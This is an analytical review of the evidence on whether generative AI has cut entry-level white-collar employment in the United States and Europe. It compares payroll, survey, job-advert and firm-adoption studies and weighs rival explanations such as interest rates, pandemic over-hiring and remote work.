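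A link between automation and lost entry-level jobs is plausible, and the way it steadily weakens with workers' age is hard to dismiss as noise. The evidence on augmentation is weaker. The occupations that rank highest for augmentation include registered nurses and general maintenance workers, whom hospitals and landlords need regardless of how people use chatbots. The occupations that rank lowest have almost no Claude use. When the researchers repeated the analysis with usage data from later releases, the automation pattern held but the augmentation pattern became mixed.

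Firms have adjusted how many people they employ, with little change in base pay. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs. Average pay could also mislead, because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with better-paid seniors, so the researchers looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires. People of all ages who stayed in exposed jobs had slightly slower raises, and young new hires' starting pay had no obvious relation to exposure. These differences are small compared with the gap of about 20 points in employment.

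### How well the sample matches the country

The sample of ADP clients overrepresents manufacturing and wholesale trade, underrepresents shops, hotels and restaurants, and includes almost no firms with fewer than ten employees. Exposed jobs also make up a larger share of employment in the sample than in the country. Total employment in the sample grew by 6.3 percent over the period, compared with 3.1 percent for all American payrolls, possibly because it includes only firms that survived throughout.

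The researchers checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell behind that in the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll data, but by only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a gap of 5.5 points to a lead of 1.1 points for the most exposed quintile, so the survey result is consistent with no gap.

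The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where one would most expect AI to matter. The gap there is 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The sources disagree in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers are 7.4 points behind in the payroll data but 24.5 points ahead in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey, and without any weights the survey's overall gap grows to 4.7 points, which still leaves most of the disagreement. Some young people may have found exposed jobs at schools, clinics and small firms that ADP's sample misses.

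A second national source also shows a real but modest change. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. For workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third of the job market, the employment share fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. They calculate that if all of those lost jobs had turned into unemployment, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage point.

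The evidence is strong that fewer young people work in exposed occupations in business services and at large firms, but it does not show that a fifth of jobs for young office workers have disappeared across the United States.

### What unemployment shows

Unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI has hardly changed relative to unexposed workers since ChatGPT's release, according to a March 2026 Anthropic study by Massenkoff and McCrory. Using the Current Population Survey, they compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30 percent with none. The small rise in unemployment among exposed workers was indistinguishable from zero. The test could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would easily have detected a white-collar Great Recession in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent.

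The unemployment test would not have detected the hiring shortfall in the payroll data. If a tenth of exposed workers were aged 22 to 25, 11 percent of their jobs disappeared, and everyone affected counted as an unemployed member of the occupation, the unemployment rate among exposed workers would rise by about 1.1 points, at the very edge of what the test can detect. But most of those people would not be counted that way. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. Entry into exposed occupations averaged 14 percent less than in 2022, while entry into unexposed ones stayed at about 2 percent a month. The drop is only just statistically significant, and the researchers found no drop among workers over 25.

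In July 2026 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, again argued that AI had not materially raised American unemployment. Fortune (2026) points out that this fits badly with repeated warnings about white-collar jobs from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. However, McCrory was describing the present, while Amodei was making a forecast.

A more recent paper, Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, November 2026), does find that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. They are losing jobs no faster than before, but they take longer to find new ones. Kaymak measures exposure by what AI can do, whereas Anthropic's measure requires evidence of use, so the results could differ because of the measure as well as the date.

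Longer searches raise unemployment even if nobody is laid off. If a share *s* of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at

*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

With *s* at 1 percent and *f* at 25 percent, the average search lasts four months and unemployment is 3.8 percent. If *f* drops to 20 percent and layoffs stay the same, the average search lasts five months and unemployment rises to 4.8 percent.

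Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found the same slowdown. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, they show that the rates at which unemployed people find work have fallen most in highly exposed occupations since 2023. Before that, the rates for more and less exposed occupations rose and fell together. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly chance of finding a job fell by 13 percentage points for workers who are almost always employed, but by only 2 points for those who lose jobs more often. In the Great Recession it fell by 19 points for the first group and 10 for the second, and they found no earlier recession in which the groups differed as much as they have recently. They measure exposure with Webb's patent index, which may capture some technologies other than generative AI.

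Borovičková and Macaluso also report that job finding fell only modestly among new entrants to the labor market. This finding and those of the studies above can both be true because they cover different people. Borovičková and Macaluso's entrants are already looking for work and counted as unemployed, while Atkinson and Yamco looked at people who go straight into a job from outside the labor force, usually from college. In the most exposed group, the share of young entrants who did this has dropped by more than 3 percentage points since late 2023. A study of the unemployed would not capture that drop.

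Workers already in exposed occupations have not left the labor force in unusual numbers either. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, found that the most exposed workers were the least likely to be out of the labor force a year later, and that the share who were had been roughly flat since 2022. Long job searches extend beyond exposed occupations. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), people out of work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic in most age and education groups. College graduates are still less likely to be among them, but their advantage is shrinking.

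### Recent graduates

New graduates are the most likely to notice a shortage of entry-level office jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for one in the summer of 2026, arguing that it might be the first year in which enough firms used AI for an effect to show. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school.

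Fairlie and Wu compared young graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 with earlier summers and found no spike. The rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so a comparison with the preceding spring would have shown a large rise in any year. The rate also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including what Fairlie and Wu call the sidelined unemployed, people who say they want a job but are not actively looking, raised the rate by nearly two points but did not produce a significant increase in 2026.

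*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau paper, tracks graduates by college major and reaches a gloomier conclusion. It gives each major an exposure score based on the jobs its graduates took before generative AI spread, so the score does not change if graduates now take different jobs. For example, if 60 percent of a major's graduates went into occupations scoring 0.7 and 40 percent into occupations scoring 0.3 (invented figures), the major would score 0.54. The researchers linked these scores to Census data on graduates' later employment and earnings.

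*Graduating into Disruption* reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for graduates of the most exposed majors, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, describes such graduates working in retail and food service. Graduates in computer science and related fields have fared worst, and Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compares their prospects with those of people who graduate into a major recession.

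Graduates as a whole are not doing that badly. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years. The share was higher after the Great Recession and was still above today's level in 2017. But an average over all graduates, including nurses and teachers, can hide a sharp decline for programmers.

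### Why the results differ

These findings look contradictory mainly because employment, unemployment and earnings measure different things. In a hypothetical class of 100 computer science graduates, for example, programmers earn $80,000 and everyone else with a job earns $40,000.

| A year after graduating | Earlier class | Recent class |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80 | 60 |
| Working in another job | 15 | 30 |
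| Looking for work | 5 | 6 |
| Back in school and not looking | 0 | 4 |

Three kinds of study could report different results for the same 100 people, and all be right. A study of jobs by occupation, like the payroll study, would report a 25 percent fall in programming jobs for young people. A study of unemployment, like Fairlie and Wu's, would find a rate of 6.3 percent instead of 5, a difference that a survey of a few hundred graduates could easily miss. A study that follows the whole class, like the Census Bureau's, would find that the employed share had fallen from 95 to 90 percent and that average earnings had fallen by about 10 percent.

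Unemployment figures for programmers in the Current Population Survey leave out graduates who have never worked as programmers, because the survey records an unemployed person's most recent job, not the one the person wants. A graduate who worked in a café during college is counted as an unemployed barista. Atkinson and Yamco chose not to sort the unemployed by exposure for this reason. Kaymak's finding of longer searches therefore applies mostly to people who have already held an exposed job, and may understate the difficulty faced by those who have not.

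The studies also cover different periods and employers. Anthropic's unemployment test came out eight months before the Cleveland Fed's paper, and the payroll study shows the gap still growing. The household survey includes people at every kind of employer but has few respondents of any given age in any given occupation, while the payroll data cover millions of workers from an unrepresentative set of firms. A survey that finds no significant change for a small group is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

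### Software, customer service and translation

The two occupations that come up most often, software development and customer service, are both in the most exposed quintile, and the payroll study finds that young people's employment has fallen substantially in both. The occupations differ in most other ways, since developers are highly paid graduates and customer service agents mostly are not, so the decline is less likely to be only the aftermath of the technology industry's hiring boom.

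Software does not explain the wider pattern either. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles barely changed, from 19.3 to 19.0 points. Removing technology companies narrowed it to 16.6. Young developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release. This may reflect real gains for them, or firms may have cut back mainly on their lowest-paid junior hires, which would raise the average pay of those who remained.

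Only 30 percent of customer service representatives told Bick and colleagues that they use AI. But Anthropic increasingly sees the occupation's main tasks in traffic from software that businesses have built on Claude. The number of representatives could therefore fall even if few of them report using AI themselves.

Translation is harder to assess. Language models translate well, so translators are obvious candidates for early job losses, but they are not among the 50 largest occupations in any of the payroll study's quintiles. Many are freelancers, and payroll data does not record a freelancer's loss of a client. A study restricted to full-time employees would miss most of the change in such an occupation, whether work grew or shrank. Stable payroll figures therefore do not show that translators, or freelance illustrators and copywriters, have kept their work.

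Even in the most exposed quintile, about 30 percent of occupations employ more 22 to 25-year-olds than in November 2022, compared with 60 percent in the least exposed quintile. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile is down about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. The decline is steeper for young women than for young men, partly because more women work in the exposed occupations that are shrinking.

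### What has happened to pay

Average pay in exposed occupations has changed little in the payroll data, but the pay premium for schooling within them may be shrinking. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) used Current Population Survey wage data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the highest-scoring quarter of occupations on the ability index of Felten, Raj and Seamans with the lowest-scoring quarter. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 percent more pay in the exposed occupations. Afterward, that premium shrank by about 0.55 points relative to the other group. For a four-year degree, this lowers the premium from about 35 percent to about 32 percent.

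The wage gain from one more year of experience rose by 0.26 points for workers with three years of experience, did not change significantly for those with 15, and fell by 0.12 points for those with 25. Employers seem to pay a little less for classroom learning and a little more for the first years of work experience, which would fit with their hiring fewer new college graduates. The changes are small, and the estimates leave out people who weren't hired, since they have no wages to measure.

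Apollo reports a much larger effect. Its economists found that pay in occupations with an observed exposure of at least 0.5 had fallen 6.7 percent behind after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. They describe the 6.7 percent as a decline in wage growth, but it appears to be a gap in the level of pay. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, which is about $4,800 each, or 6.7 percent of a salary of about $72,000. They put the effect at 24.3 percent for service workers and found none for top earners.

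A 24.3 percent fall in pay over three years would be extraordinary, and the estimate probably rests on very few occupations, because hardly any service jobs come near a score of 0.5. The payroll study, which uses millions of pay records, found that pay changed less than employment, the reverse of Apollo's overall pattern. Base pay leaves out bonuses and commissions, so the two measures of pay can differ somewhat, but not by enough to make the 24.3 percent figure credible. The 13 percent fall in graduates' earnings is easier to believe, because a graduate who takes a shop job instead of an office job loses far more than that even if no employer cuts wages.

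### The missing hires

If firms are hiring fewer people instead of dismissing them, the lost jobs are ones that were never created, and nobody can count those directly. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US. They estimated that white-collar employment would be about 33.4 million if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. It is about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million jobs, or 4.5 percent, lower. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

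Unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count, the gap of 1.5 million depends on the choice of trend. The period from 2005 to 2019 includes a deep recession and a long recovery, so a different starting year would give a different trend. Office employment might not have kept growing at its old pace. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

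The Dallas Fed's estimate is far smaller, at 0.1 percentage point of national unemployment, or roughly 170,000 people. It covers only workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third of jobs, and only up to September 2025, so it is probably too low as a count of all missing hires. The 1.5 million figure covers white-collar workers of all ages and includes the slowdown from all causes. The number of jobs missing because of AI could be anywhere between the two estimates, or below both.

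Job advertisements should help, since they record employers' intentions before anyone is hired, but Federal Reserve economists disagree about what they show. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, found little sign that advertisements for exposed occupations had fallen more than others since ChatGPT's release. The Dallas Fed's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports the beginnings of an effect. The Burning Glass researchers report that in industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average, while across the economy the share was almost unchanged.

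Job advertisements are a poor substitute for hiring records. They cost little to post, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite experimental work in which AI led employers to post more jobs that they were less intent on filling. Hiring can therefore fall while the number of advertisements holds steady. Payroll records do not have this problem, which is a good reason to give them more weight on hiring, at least for the large firms they cover.

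## How much of the change did AI cause?

Since November 2022, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen about 18 points behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. Treating that gap as the effect of AI requires an assumption: without AI, both groups of occupations would have grown at the same rate. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. It takes the change in employment in exposed jobs, *E*, and subtracts the change in unexposed jobs, *U*, between a date before ChatGPT (0) and a date after it (1):

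effect = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

The subtraction removes anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession that cut all employment by a tenth. Anything that hit them differently stays in the result, whether or not it had to do with AI. Suppose employment in unexposed jobs stays at 100 throughout, and employment in exposed jobs follows one of three invented paths:

| What happened in exposed jobs | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
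|---|---|---|---|---|
| A steady decline that began before ChatGPT | 115 | 105 | 100 | 90 |
| A pandemic boom and a return to normal | 90 | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| A loss caused by AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The formula gives −10 in every row when 2024 is compared with 2022, but AI caused the change only in the bottom row. The other two rows have a pre-trend, a difference that was already developing before the event. Data from earlier years reveal the pre-trend, but correcting for it also requires a judgment about how it would have continued. In a steady decline, the value would have kept falling after 2024, while in a return from a boom it would have stopped at 90.

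### Holding other differences constant

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who ran the Stanford payroll study, tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table gives the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles for workers aged 22 to 25, using firms with records back to 2018. The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

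| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

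With all the controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. Its range runs from a gap as large as the original to no gap at all, so it is weak evidence either for or against an effect of AI. The controls are also only as good as the measures they use, which matters most for interest rates.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The job market for workers in AI-exposed occupations was already worsening in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupational group were to claim benefits. Workers in exposed groups, such as computing, usually claim much less often than those in groups such as construction. This gap widened during the pandemic and began to shrink in early 2022. After ChatGPT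 came out, claims in the most exposed groups leveled off instead of rising faster.

The same researchers examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduating classes from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. The gaps opened before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), found that job adverts for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The economists add that firms could hardly have reorganized around AI so quickly. Nearly half of the early decline in young people's software and customer service jobs had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which offered companies data protection.

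*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares jobs more and less exposed to AI inside the same firm in the same month. In that comparison, the decline in employment for young workers became significant only in 2024, and the paper attributes the earlier decline at least partly to other factors. But by October 2025, the within-firm decline had reached about 16 percent and showed no sign of reversing. If AI's effect began in 2024, a gap measured from November 2022 overstates it by an unknown amount.

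The insurance records are weaker evidence about young people than about everyone else. Graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim benefits, so they don't appear in the records when firms stop hiring juniors. The LinkedIn profiles do not have this problem. Employers might also have cut hiring because they expected better tools, but few could have foreseen ChatGPT in the spring of 2022. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot reached the public that June, which could matter for programmers but not for office clerks, whose unemployment risk rose at about the same time. Something other than generative AI was therefore pushing exposed jobs down in 2022. It is unclear whether the same cause also explains a gap that was still growing in 2026.

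### Higher interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, just as adverts for exposed jobs peaked. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for expansion. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive to the cost of capital. They calculate that these industries employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Adverts for exposed jobs also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

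Frank and colleagues tested the idea with a statistical model that allowed exposed groups to respond to interest rates differently from other groups. In that model, exposure after ChatGPT's launch had no significant relation to unemployment risk. Without interest rates in the model, the relation was large. But the effects of interest rates and the ChatGPT period are hard to separate, because the Fed's rate rose from near zero to almost 4 percent in the eight months before the launch and stayed high for years afterward. The model has little data outside those eight months that can distinguish the two. The result shows that interest rates fit the records well, but it can't show that AI had no effect.

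Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. Researchers writing for ProMarket, an economics publication, used that gap to separate the effects of the two events on job adverts. They analysed every advert on the Swedish public employment service's site and found little evidence that ChatGPT explains the fall in adverts.

The Stanford team's reply uses a measure by Zens and co-authors of how much employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. On that measure, exposed jobs are less sensitive than average, because construction and similar work respond most, and controlling for this sensitivity leaves the gap at 17.8 points. But Zens and co-authors estimated the measure from interest rate changes before 2020, and it mainly picks up effects on industries that make goods. It may miss what happened to software companies in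 2022, and it does not distinguish young workers from older ones.

The gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilized and started to fall, which is better evidence against this explanation. The US Census Bureau economist Tucker (2026) estimates in *You're (not) Hired* that monetary policy through 2023 could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025. Tucker used government records grouped by state and industry rather than by occupation. Tucker finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of these groups fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's introduction, mainly because hiring dropped immediately. Interest rates don't explain why hiring fell so much more there than elsewhere. But the immediate drop is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because few companies were using it yet.

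### Pandemic over-hiring

Many technology and office employers hired heavily in 2021 and may have spent the following years correcting for it. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) tracks hiring at 5,414 large companies that use GitHub to store and manage their code. Their monthly hiring of technical staff rose from 2.5 to 3 percent of the technical workforce during 2021, then began to fall in March 2022. Between January 2022 and December 2024, hiring fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent a month even at companies that never bought Copilot.

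In the payroll data, the reversal of an earlier employment boom accounts for less than half of young workers' decline since the peak. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in the most exposed quintile rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. It had already returned to that level by November 2022, and a simple correction should have stopped there.

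Companies correcting for overhiring can also cut back too far. A company that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 had too many 25-year-olds in 2023, and might have hired almost no beginners until that surplus was gone. Such a pause is plausible for a year or two but harder to believe in 2026. The gap also extends beyond computer occupations, which weighs against both this explanation and a 2022 tax change that stopped American companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software.

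### Remote work

Beginners are harder to train when their colleagues work from home, so companies that moved to remote work may have preferred people who already knew the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have mistaken this effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Office jobs are easy to do from home and highly exposed to AI, so comparing jobs by their exposure to AI also means comparing remote jobs with on-site ones.

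The fall in early-career workers' share of new hires is more closely linked to remote and hybrid work than to AI, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*. The finding is based on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The decline started in early 2022 in all four countries.

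The payroll data do not support remote work as the main explanation. Controlling for it reduces the Stanford gap only from 17.9 points to 15.2 or 17.3, depending on the measure. Even among jobs that cannot be done from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations than in others. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. They suggest that the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job adverts. Lambert and Schindler also defined juniors by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age.

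Neither team has many remote jobs with low exposure to compare with highly exposed ones, because only two occupations suited to remote work are in the least exposed quintile. Remote work may also have made it easier for companies to adopt AI. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate pieces of digital work that a machine could then take over. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) links companies' remote work in 2021 and 2022 to their later mentions of generative AI in job adverts. If Deming is right, the two explanations overlap, and statistical controls cannot cleanly separate the effects of remote work from those of AI.

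### A general fall in hiring

American employers have been hiring fewer people of every age, and a general slowdown can look like a problem specific to young office workers. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) considers the low hiring rate a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the Stanford data may reflect this slowdown, because a cut in hiring shrinks the youngest age group first, whatever the reason for the cut.

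That explains a gap between young and older workers, but it explains a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs only if people enter the two kinds of work at different ages. Suppose accounting firms recruit at 22 and warehouses at 18, and both stop hiring for a year. The number of accountants aged 22 to 25 falls by about a quarter, because no new 22-year-olds have joined. The number of warehouse workers of that age doesn't fall, because last year's 21-year-olds have moved into the group, and the shortage appears among those aged 18 to 21. Accounting would seem to have been hit harder in the Stanford data, even though both employers stopped hiring for the same length of time.

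Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar gaps in occupations that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, where the starting ages are much closer. They also argue that firms have cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs more than an ordinary slowdown would imply. A general fall in hiring therefore probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that adverts for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell in parallel, as they would in a general hiring freeze, though adverts are a weak guide to hiring.

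### Education as a rival or a route

The share of graduates in an occupation is the only control that halves the gap, and how to interpret this depends on why the share matters. It may reflect a cause other than AI. For example, students who took some of their college classes online may have learned less, which may have made employers warier of recent graduates. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so this would affect them more even without AI. Controlling for education would then correctly remove an effect that AI didn't cause.

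AI's effect might instead work through education. Language models are good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, so the jobs AI replaces most easily may be those that hire people for that knowledge. Controlling for education would then remove part of AI's real effect. If the true effect were 18 points and worked entirely through what graduates know, controlling for a perfect measure of that knowledge would reduce the estimate to zero. The regression estimate would be the same in either case, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues present 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

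They also looked separately at occupations with many and few graduates. Where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so worse schooling cannot be the whole explanation. Where more than 70 percent have a degree, employment fell overall, and exposure made little difference. This second pattern is consistent with a problem that affects all graduates. It would also appear if AI had reduced hiring across graduate jobs and the exposure scores ranked those jobs badly. The scores do differ much more in how they rank desk jobs than in how they separate desk jobs from manual ones.

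Frank and colleagues found some evidence against AI as the cause. Using university syllabi, they found that graduates whose courses covered more material that language models can handle had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release, and higher first salaries in exposed occupations. These results would be unlikely if AI had made such courses worthless. The study compares graduates only with each other, so it cannot show whether AI left them all worse off. The salaries are also estimates from a model, and the syllabi end in 2017.

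### Freelance platforms

Freelance work offers a quicker test of AI's effect, because a client who can get an article from a chatbot can stop posting the job right away, without waiting for a hiring round or for an employee to leave. Freelance data also cover translators and writers, most of whom don't appear in payroll records.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) reviews several studies of freelance platforms and reports that generative AI generally reduced demand or earnings for work it does easily, such as writing and translation. Another review, *Across the Atlantic* by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, emphasizes that work moved between tasks instead of shrinking everywhere, and that demand rose for skills that complement AI.

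The decline in freelance writing on online platforms is some of the most direct evidence that AI can replace paid work. But these platforms handle small, separate jobs for clients with no further obligation to the worker, and those jobs are the easiest to hand to software. Employees also do many tasks that nobody would post as a separate job, so the decline is a poor guide to what will happen to a company's communications department. A drop on one platform may also include work that has moved to another.

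### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

Interest rates and over-hiring affect whole companies, so comparing exposed and unexposed jobs within each company removes much of their influence. Bagnoli and colleagues made this comparison using online career profiles from large firms in the United States and the European Union. Between October 2022 and October 2025, employment at the second rung of the career ladder fell 5.3 percent in the most exposed fifth of American jobs relative to the least exposed fifth. The relative decline in the EU was 4.0 percent. At the entry level, it was about 3 percent in both places.

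These declines are much smaller than 18 points, but the studies are hard to compare. Bagnoli and colleagues define early careers by seniority instead of age, and their exposure score draws partly on the tone of news coverage. The similarity between the two continents suggests a common cause, which could be AI, but both also went through a pandemic, a period of remote work and rising interest rates. The within-firm comparison cannot account for a shock that affects one kind of job at every company, such as a surplus of programmers.

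Wang, Wei and Wang used job adverts to study whether firms change which jobs they advertise or what those jobs involve. They had a language model rate how exposed the tasks in each advert were to AI, using a sample of 9.4 million American adverts from 2021 to mid-2025. Average exposure declined through 2023 before partly recovering. From the third quarter of 2023, a shift toward less exposed jobs accounted for 52 percent of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for about 39 percent. The rest came from the two happening together. Rising interest rates could easily cause the shift between jobs by reducing office hiring, but they are a less obvious reason for firms to change the tasks within a job. Neither study observes which firms use AI.

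### Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not

If AI caused the hiring gap, the gap should be larger at firms that use AI than at firms that don't. The Stanford team cannot test this because its payroll data don't identify the firms, so it instead grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the labor force. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest use. But states with many technology companies probably also use Claude more, so a collapse in technology hiring would produce a similar pattern.

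Studies using CVs and job adverts disagree. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes two of them. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger linked AI adoption to slower hiring of juniors, while Baird and co-authors found that firms that adopted Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger infer adoption from the AI skills listed in firms' job adverts, so they may miss firms whose staff simply use a chatbot.

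Denmark has better data, because researchers can link surveys on AI use to official records of every employee's pay. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. Young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations had fallen, as in the United States, but it had fallen no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in others. One likely reason is that 85 percent of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks.

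*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler 2026), published by Denmark's central bank in September 2026, reported a very different result. It compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no use. It projected each firm's employment from its path in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far employment departed from that projection. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' employment was about 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025.

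The whole effect came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15 percent below trend. Larger adopters stayed on trend overall, though they too shifted staff from exposed to less exposed occupations. Adopters dismissed no more people than before but hired fewer. Employment in their exposed occupations was 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Wages did not change.

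Timing explains only part of the difference between the two Danish studies. By the end of 2024, when Humlum and Vestergaard's data end, the gap in the central bank's study was already close to 6 percent. The studies differ more in their comparison groups. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of the workers Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed had used one on the job. A comparison with those workplaces measures the effect of encouraging chatbot use more than the effect of AI, which it would understate. Bonin and colleagues' comparison firms reported no AI use. An effect that exists only in small firms is also easy to miss in an average that includes larger workplaces.

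The central bank's method also has a weakness, since 2021 and 2022 were unusual years. Suppose future adopters grew by 6 percent a year in that period and other firms by 2 percent, and then every firm grew by 2 percent a year. After three years, the adopters would be 11 percent below their old path (1.02³ / 1.06³ ≈ 0.89) and the others exactly on theirs, even if AI had no effect. Adopters did follow their trends closely before 2023, but this is weak evidence for the method because the researchers estimated the trends from those same years. The larger drop in exposed occupations suggests that AI was the cause. But about half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, which makes it less likely that they hired less because AI saved them money.

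Bonin and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect. They calculate that only about a quarter of the link between an industry's AI exposure and its loss of employment comes from adoption. The rest arises because exposed industries have more firms that are shrinking anyway.

### Firms choose to adopt

All these comparisons can mislead because companies decide for themselves whether to use AI, and their reasons may also affect how many people they hire. A fast-growing company may buy every new tool, which makes AI look good for employment. A company in trouble may buy AI and stop hiring, both to cut costs, which makes AI look harmful. Companies that adopt AI may also win customers from rivals, so jobs may be lost at firms that never used the tool.

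Raymond and Dillon show how badly comparisons between companies that adopt AI and companies that don't can mislead. Companies that later bought Copilot had hired especially heavily in 2021. Relative to companies that never bought it, their technical hiring fell 10.1 percent after ChatGPT's launch and their technical headcount rose 6.7 percent. The same data could be used to claim that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them. Both numbers mainly reflect the 2021 hiring boom, which left adopters with larger staffs and less need to keep hiring at the old pace.

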